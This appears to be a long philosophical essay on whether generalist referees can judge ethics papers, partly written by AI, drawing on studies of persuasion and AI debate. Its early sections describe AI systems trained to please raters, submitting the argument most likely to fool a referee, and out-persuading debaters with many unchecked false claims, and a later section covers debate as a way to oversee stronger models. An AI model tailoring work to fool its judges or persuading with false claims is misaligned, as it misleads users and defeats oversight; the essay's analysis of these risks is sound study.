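An AI system might also produce arguments that are harder to judge than ordinary submissions, because developers can train it to produce whatever judges like. Suppose a referee catches 80% of bad arguments, so a single bad argument has a 20% chance of getting past her. Now suppose an AI system drafts ten bad arguments with different faults, accurately predicts her reaction to each, and submits one that will convince her, if there is one. If she has a 20% chance of missing each fault, independently of the others, at least one of the ten will get past her about 89% of the time, even though she is as good a judge as before.

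An AI system can learn to please its judges without anyone intending it. In a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers, and training makes the system produce more of the kinds they rate highly. If philosophers give higher ratings to papers with confident replies to objections, the system will learn to write confident replies, whether or not they are any good. A human author who gets three referee reports a year learns much more slowly what referees like.

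In the comments on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a reader argued that philosophy that only looks good is one case of a general problem, since people could also reward an AI system for economic policies that look good but are harmful. The reader therefore thought researchers should work on training systems to be honest and competent in general, instead of concentrating on philosophy. The reader also expected people to notice easily if AI systems were bad at philosophy, and then to refuse to hand over power to them.

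Wei Dai answered that we could probably recover from bad economic policies. He was more worried that developers would optimise AI systems for persuasion, and that people wouldn't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. Someone convinced by such an argument might, for instance, want to make her current values permanent.

The reader is right that the cause is the same in both cases, and a general solution might help with philosophy too. If training made a system honest about code and medicine, it might also stop offering ethical arguments that it could recognise as bad. But an honest system can still be mistaken. If it learned what a good ethical argument is from human ratings, it may also have learned the raters' mistakes, and it would then sincerely recommend bad arguments. Programmers and economists can sometimes find such mistakes by seeing what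 the code or the policy does. A judge of ethics has to find them by thinking about the argument, and the system may have learned to produce arguments whose flaws that kind of thinking misses.

People might not notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy. In a study by Meng and colleagues, raters who had studied philosophy gave GPT-4.5's answers higher marks than professors' answers. The scores don't show whether GPT-4.5's answers were better or the raters failed to notice that they were worse.

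So far, AI systems don't always tailor their work to the judge, even when they can. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that reviewers would use the conference's scoring form, but found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to get a better score. The agents started with exciting claims and gave them up when the experiments didn't support them. When the AI reviewer criticised their methods, they mostly added caveats, which made the papers more honest but less readable.

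### Many claims, true or false

Conversations designed to change people's minds are a better test of Dai's worry about persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. The 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people an average of 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for weeks. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by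 about 7 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote almost 300 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

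Many of these claims were false, but the accuracy of a speaker's claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the speaker had made things up. Listeners felt they had learned more when they heard more claims, whether the extra claims were true or false. If progress in ethics is growth in understanding, this is another reason for a judge not to rely on her feeling that a paper has taught her something.

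A referee is in a better position than these listeners. She has weeks instead of minutes, she doesn't have to reply, and she can reread any sentence that seems doubtful. Most claims in an ethics paper also can't be looked up. But an AI system could easily write a paper with more objections and replies than she has time to check. Suppose it answers 30 objections, three of the answers fail, and she has time to examine ten answers. If she picks the ten at random, she will miss all three bad answers about 28% of the time. An ethicist would do better if she knew which objections had caused the most trouble in the past and started with those.

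In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew relatively much about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). The difference is small, but the participants were members of the public, and even the well-informed ones may have known far less about the policy than an ethicist knows about average utilitarianism.

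The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. A referee who doubts her own enthusiasm for a paper could wait a few months and see whether it still convinces her. She would have to reread it first, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

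## Can a generalist judge borrow the specialist's knowledge?

An ethicist who knows which objections have caused the most trouble could tell the philosopher of language where to look. Supporters of the intermediate view can therefore say that a judge needs access to knowledge of the debate but doesn't need to have it herself. She could ask specialists for reports, listen to them debate, or apply a written standard for good philosophy.

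### When specialists disagree

Suppose the philosopher of language edits a general philosophy journal and receives a longer version of the paper on average utilitarianism. Its last section attacks an amended theory, on which adding people whose lives are worse than nothing, without affecting anyone else, always makes an outcome worse. In all other cases, the outcome with the higher average is better. The author compares three outcomes:

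| Outcome | Who is in it | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| X | Ten people at −100 | −100 |
| Y | The same ten at −100, and ten more at −90 | −95 |
| Z | The same twenty people as in Y, all at −95 | −95 |

X is better than Y, because Y only adds people in torment to X. Z is better than X, because it has a higher average and the exception doesn't apply when the first ten people are also affected. So Z should be better than Y. But Y and Z contain the same people and have the same average, so the theory also implies that they are equally good.

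One ethicist recommends rejecting the paper because Parfit published the torment objection in 1984. Another recommends accepting it because the argument about X, Y and Z is new. The editor can settle this disagreement by looking up Parfit's objection and comparing it with the last section.

The first referee says that defenders could extend the exception, so that an outcome is never better than another if it contains more people whose lives are worse than nothing. Z would no longer be better than X. The second referee objects that two people at −1 would then not be better than one person at −100. The first replies that every rival theory has implications at least as bad.

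The editor can check the objection about two people at −1 without knowing any ethics. But to assess the reply, she would have to know what the rival theories imply. The first referee could give her examples, such as the Sadistic Conclusion, but he would choose them, and she would still have to decide which implication is worse.

Allen (2019), in *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony?*, helps explain why some of these disagreements are easier to settle than others. He thinks we can usually rely on other people to tell us who defends a theory and what it commits them to, but shouldn't take their word for whether the theory is true, or even for whether there is a compelling argument for it. The editor can borrow the first kind of knowledge fairly easily, and can often check it in a library.

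### Which referee should she trust?

The editor could instead try to find out which referee is more reliable. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- whether other experts agree
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their credentials
- whether they have interests or biases that might distort their judgement
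- their track records.

Levy argues that it takes expertise to use this evidence well. He warns that a fluent reply may only show rhetorical skill. Agreement among other experts is better evidence, but only if they didn't all take their opinion from the same few people. Experts in every field have to rely on each other to some extent, and an outsider can't easily tell how much is too much. The editor might learn that most population ethicists side with the first referee, but not whether they reached that view independently.

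Credentials won't help a generalist judge decide which referee to trust if both are professors. Either referee may also have an interest in the outcome, since one might have spent years defending average utilitarianism and the other attacking it.

Track records are useful for some purposes. Levy points out that if your new brake pads work, your mechanic is probably good at replacing brake pads, but this doesn't show that you needed new ones. Similarly, a referee's publications show that she can write papers that journals accept, but not that her verdicts on moral theories are true, and ethics provides no feedback that would show this.

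Levy thinks we use evidence like Goldman's to extend trust we already have, as when an editor trusts a referee because a colleague she trusts recommended him. This works well if her trust in the colleague was justified. An experienced editor with good contacts may therefore choose referees well without knowing much ethics. An AI laboratory that has never dealt with ethicists is in a worse position, because it has no trusted colleague to ask.

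### Should she just defer?

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that laypeople usually do better to rely on experts than to weigh the arguments themselves. If you can use only one of two instruments, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, you should use the more reliable one, even if the other is your own eyes. When experts agree, a layperson who thinks the issue through will either reach the same answer, which gains her nothing, or a different one, which is probably wrong. When experts disagree, Huemer recommends suspending judgement, because if they can't settle the question, a layperson probably can't either. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* also defends deferring to experts, and argues that the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking helps conspiracy theories spread.

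An editor can use both the specialist's judgment and her own. Suppose the specialist judges 80% of papers correctly, the editor judges 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If half the papers deserve publication, they will be right about 86% of the time when they agree, and the specialist will be right about 73% of the time when they disagree. The editor's own reading should therefore affect how confident she is in the specialist's verdict, but shouldn't lead her to overrule it.

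If two equally good specialists disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and her own opinion gives her a 60% chance of being right. A third specialist would raise that to 80%, so she should usually ask one before breaking the tie herself. But this assumes that specialists are as reliable on papers that divide them as on other papers. Huemer would take their disagreement as a sign that they are not, so a third report might be little more reliable than her own opinion. He also worries that people who combine their own impressions with those of experts will give their own too much weight.

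An editor can't suspend judgement forever, because the author is waiting for a decision. Huemer's argument also applies most clearly to questions on which many experts have published their views. He accepts that people may have to think for themselves about questions that nobody has publicly discussed, and nobody has discussed a new paper yet. He also makes an exception for experts who are too biased to reason properly, which might include a referee whose life's work the paper attacks.

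Another of Huemer's examples is a problem for the separation view. A student who has passed a critical thinking course tells you he has studied ethical non-cognitivism thoroughly and concluded it is correct. (Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements express attitudes and are not true or false.) You probably wouldn't adopt the view just because he had. But if his reasoning isn't reliable enough for you, Huemer asks, why should it be reliable enough for him? The philosopher of language has far more training than the student, but if another editor shouldn't rely on her unaided verdict about average utilitarianism, she has the same reason to doubt it herself.

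### Taking a philosopher's word for it

If the editor simply defers, she gets a verdict without understanding the reasons for it. Allen thinks this is a particular problem in philosophy. We can reasonably believe that black holes exist because a physicist says so, but it seems odd to believe that free will is compatible with determinism because a distinguished philosopher says so. Allen thinks that appreciating the reasons for what we accept is an essential part of philosophy, and that no one can make us appreciate them just by telling us they are good.

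The editor might reply that she doesn't need to appreciate the reasons. Doctors rely on other people's analyses of blood samples, as Allen acknowledges. To publish a paper, she only has to believe that it is an advance, not that its conclusion is true, and she can sensibly publish it if every specialist she asks says it is an advance. But whether a paper is an advance depends partly on how good its arguments are, so on Allen's view she shouldn't believe that on testimony alone either. And on a prize committee, she might have to compare an essay in ethics with one in the philosophy of language. If the specialists in each field recommend the essay from their field, she will need to understand what is good about both.

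A good report can help her understand an objection instead of taking the referee's word for it. If he explains that the extended exception fails because it makes two people at −1 no better than one person at −100, she can see the problem for herself. She still has to trust that he hasn't left out a more important objection or a good reply.

Another reason for caution, according to Allen, is that philosophers' reasons may depend partly on temperament and taste. Bertrand Russell compared giving up British idealism to escaping from a hothouse onto a windy headland. A referee who finds a theory stuffy in this way may reject it for reasons the editor wouldn't share.

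Allen tentatively suggests that philosophical belief may not aim at truth. If he is right, Huemer's argument, which is about how to acquire true beliefs and avoid false ones, doesn't apply to philosophy. A less drastic explanation of why deferring to experts about free will seems odd is that they disagree with each other, while physicists agree that black holes exist. Allen doubts that this is the whole explanation, because philosophers often disagree for their entire careers without thinking each other irrational.

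### Borrowing an opponent

Peter van Inwagen counts an argument as successful only if it convinces ideal agnostics who also hear from an ideal opponent. *The Problem of Evil and the Argument from Evil* (Gifford Lectures, 2002) describes this test as an idealised Oxford Union debate. Unlike the philosopher of language, the agnostics don't need to know the objections beforehand, because the opponent will raise them.

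Van Inwagen chose this test because he thought the alternatives were too demanding. *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2007) describes two that he rejects. The first requires an argument to convince everyone who understands it. Robert Nozick joked that as a young man he had wanted arguments so powerful that anyone who understood the premises but did not accept the conclusion would die. The second requires an argument to convert a committed opponent.

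But van Inwagen concludes that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis passes his own test either. According to *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* (2017), he infers this from how much philosophers disagree. If some argument could convince every ideal agnostic, we would expect more agreement than we find. Fischer and Tognazzini wonder why he treats this result as a reason to reject the other tests but not his own. David Alexander objects that, on van Inwagen's account, anyone agnostic about a philosophical thesis should remain agnostic for ever. The test also wouldn't help an editor choose between papers, since nearly all of them would fail.

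Fischer and Tognazzini suggest a weaker test, under which an argument succeeds to some degree if it makes the agnostics more inclined to accept its conclusion. Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, adds that van Inwagen never says clearly how much evidence the agnostics should demand. Suppose a debate raises their confidence that average utilitarianism is false from 50% to 70%. The argument succeeds if it only has to persuade them that the conclusion is more likely than not, but fails if it has to persuade them beyond reasonable doubt.

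Van Inwagen compares the agnostics to a criminal jury, which would suggest the stricter standard. Hanna thinks this comparison is misleading, because a jury also decides whether to hold someone criminally liable. An editor who publishes a mistaken argument usually does much less harm than a jury that convicts an innocent person, so she can accept weaker evidence. Someone who intends to act on an ethical argument might reasonably demand stronger evidence.

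Even a perfect debate about average utilitarianism wouldn't tell the editor whether the paper is an advance, because the torment objection would persuade agnostics just as well today as in 1984. Fischer and Tognazzini also point out that an argument may be valuable because it clarifies a concept or helps us see a puzzle, even if it changes nobody's mind about the conclusion. It would be better to debate whether the paper is an advance. The opponent could then mention Parfit, and the proponent could explain what the last section adds.

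Real debates also have less competent opponents and no agreed way to decide who has won. IAI's *Should We Do Philosophy In Dialogue or Debate?* compares the discussion after a philosophy lecture to a chess match in which the players can dispute the rules and the chair isn't a referee. Listeners may disagree about who did better because they already accept different theories. If the two judges of the paper on expensive watches listened to a debate about it, one might find the appeal to our intuitions about shopping decisive, while the other might think it begged the question.

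### AI debates with and without an answer key

Researchers have tested debates between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue for different answers to questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

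*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which debate helped human judges assess disputed factual claims. Two copies of GPT-4o used reference sources to argue for three rounds about whether a claim was true, and the judge could question either of them. For comparison, other judges heard from a single copy that argued for an assigned answer.

Two papers from 2026 also report that debate can help weak judges, but give reasons for caution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that many experiments test judges who lack decisive evidence. Earlier researchers found that debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. That makes sense if debate helps most when a judge is missing information. One quotation can settle a question about a story, but a judge who can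 already see a whole logic problem needs help with the reasoning.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what the judges believed before the debates, and its title gives the main result. If this result is typical, an editor with too many submissions can't assume that a cheap AI model could judge the debates for her.

Judging ethics is partly like judging the story, because an objection the editor has never heard of is like a page she can't read. A debater could quote the objection to her, and if the quote is from Parfit, a program could check that he really wrote it. But judging ethics is also partly like judging the logic problem, because once she has heard all the objections and replies, she still has to decide how strong they are.

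These experiments also had answer keys, so the researchers could tell when a debate had corrected a judge's wrong answer about a story. We have no answer key for average utilitarianism, so if the philosopher of language changes her mind about it after a debate, we can't tell whether the debate corrected her. Experimenters often use an expert's answer as the key, but different ethicists would give them different answers.

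Debate works best if it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. This is plausible for questions about a story, because a debater with the right answer can find passages that support it, while their opponent has to take passages out of context. Nobody knows whether true moral theories are easier to defend than false ones. If they aren't, a judge listening to two equally persuasive AI systems might choose whichever theory she already found more attractive.

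Researchers could still test whether debate helps a judge borrow a specialist's knowledge. They could choose papers that omit a serious published objection, then have some generalists listen to a debate about each paper while others consult a single adviser. They could then count how many in each group learned about the objection and could explain why it mattered.

### Could a written standard replace the specialist?

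If philosophers agreed on explicit standards for good work, a generalist might be able to apply them without asking anyone. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis tries to take a first step towards such standards. He defines philosophical reasoning as finding a set of concepts that divides a domain of reality into parts people can study separately. In his view, good concepts are compact, allow accurate predictions, and apply to nearly everything in the domain.

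Ruthenis gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning materials released. Wood gets lighter when it burns, so phlogiston seemed to have weight. But metals get heavier, so in metals it had to have negative weight. The concept fitted each experiment only because chemists adjusted it afterwards. A judge could look for the same fault in a moral theory by checking whether it needs a new exception for every case.

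He thinks his account also applies to ethics. Someone who notices that she doesn't like to steal, kill or make people cry might summarise this as not wanting to hurt people. She could then look for values that a whole society shares, and eventually for human values in general.

But Ruthenis acknowledges that people sometimes have to choose which reactions to leave out. For example, they might ignore violent criminals when working out what a society should strive for. Utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether to leave out our horror at the surgeon who kills one patient to save five, so a judge who applied Ruthenis's standard would first have to take a side. Ruthenis also treats lasting disagreement about which concepts to use as a sign that nobody has found the right ones. By that standard, no current moral theory would count as a success, and an editor would get little help in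 choosing which paper to publish.

His essay won $6,000, the second-largest prize in AI Impacts' competition, which received 90 entries. David Manley, a philosopher and one of the judges, liked much of it but thought it defined one thing philosophers characteristically do, not philosophy as a whole. The paper on average utilitarianism illustrates the problem, because it could be an advance by refuting an amendment even though it introduces no new concepts. Another judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, found the essay thought-provoking but said it made many claims without arguing for them.

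The most relevant comment came from Bradford Saad, an academic philosopher with only moderate knowledge of the online community from which Ruthenis drew many of his ideas. Saad recognised many of the essay's interesting ideas from that community's writings, and said he would have greatly overestimated the essay's originality if he had known nothing about those writings. He was a generalist judge in one respect, but he had read enough to notice the gap in his knowledge and warn readers about it, which a rule telling him to reward originality would not have enabled him to do.

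### What the borrower needs to know

All these arrangements require the editor to ask questions and assess the answers. Sometimes she needs very little knowledge to do this. IAI's article describes a lecture by a well-known Nietzsche scholar, who said that taking Nietzsche seriously would make a person's life radically unconventional. An undergraduate asked why, then, he was a professor giving a conventional lecture to a student society. The scholar said he didn't see how the question was relevant. Everyone else in the room did, because they only had to compare his reply with what he had just said in the lecture.

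An editor can often notice a bad reply in an ethics paper in the same way. Suppose the paper on kidney sales argues that poor people can't freely consent because they have no acceptable alternative. If it answers the objection about dangerous jobs by saying that those jobs are well paid, it misses the point, because a person who sells a kidney is also paid and might still have no acceptable alternative.

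He might instead accept that poor people don't freely consent to dangerous jobs either, but say that banning those jobs would make them even worse off. This answers the objection, but a good generalist will immediately ask whether banning kidney sales would also make poor people worse off. If she doesn't know whether anyone has already dealt with that question, she can ask a specialist.

She couldn't have asked it if she had misunderstood the dispute. At a minimum, she needs to know what the main terms mean, which positions people defend, which objections specialists take most seriously, and roughly how each side replies. For average utilitarianism, she would need to know that some objections concern which outcomes are better and others concern what people ought to do, or she might accept a reply to one kind as a reply to the other. She could learn most of this from a survey article and a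 conversation with an ethicist. These are largely facts about who thinks what, so even Allen would let her take the ethicist's word for most of them.

The editor won't have heard of some objections, but she can ask each referee for the strongest one that the author doesn't mention, and for the best reply to it. She can then show each referee's answers to the other. If both referees are on the same side, they may leave out the same objection, so at least one of them should hold the view that the paper attacks. To choose that referee, the editor has to know enough about the debate to tell who holds that view.
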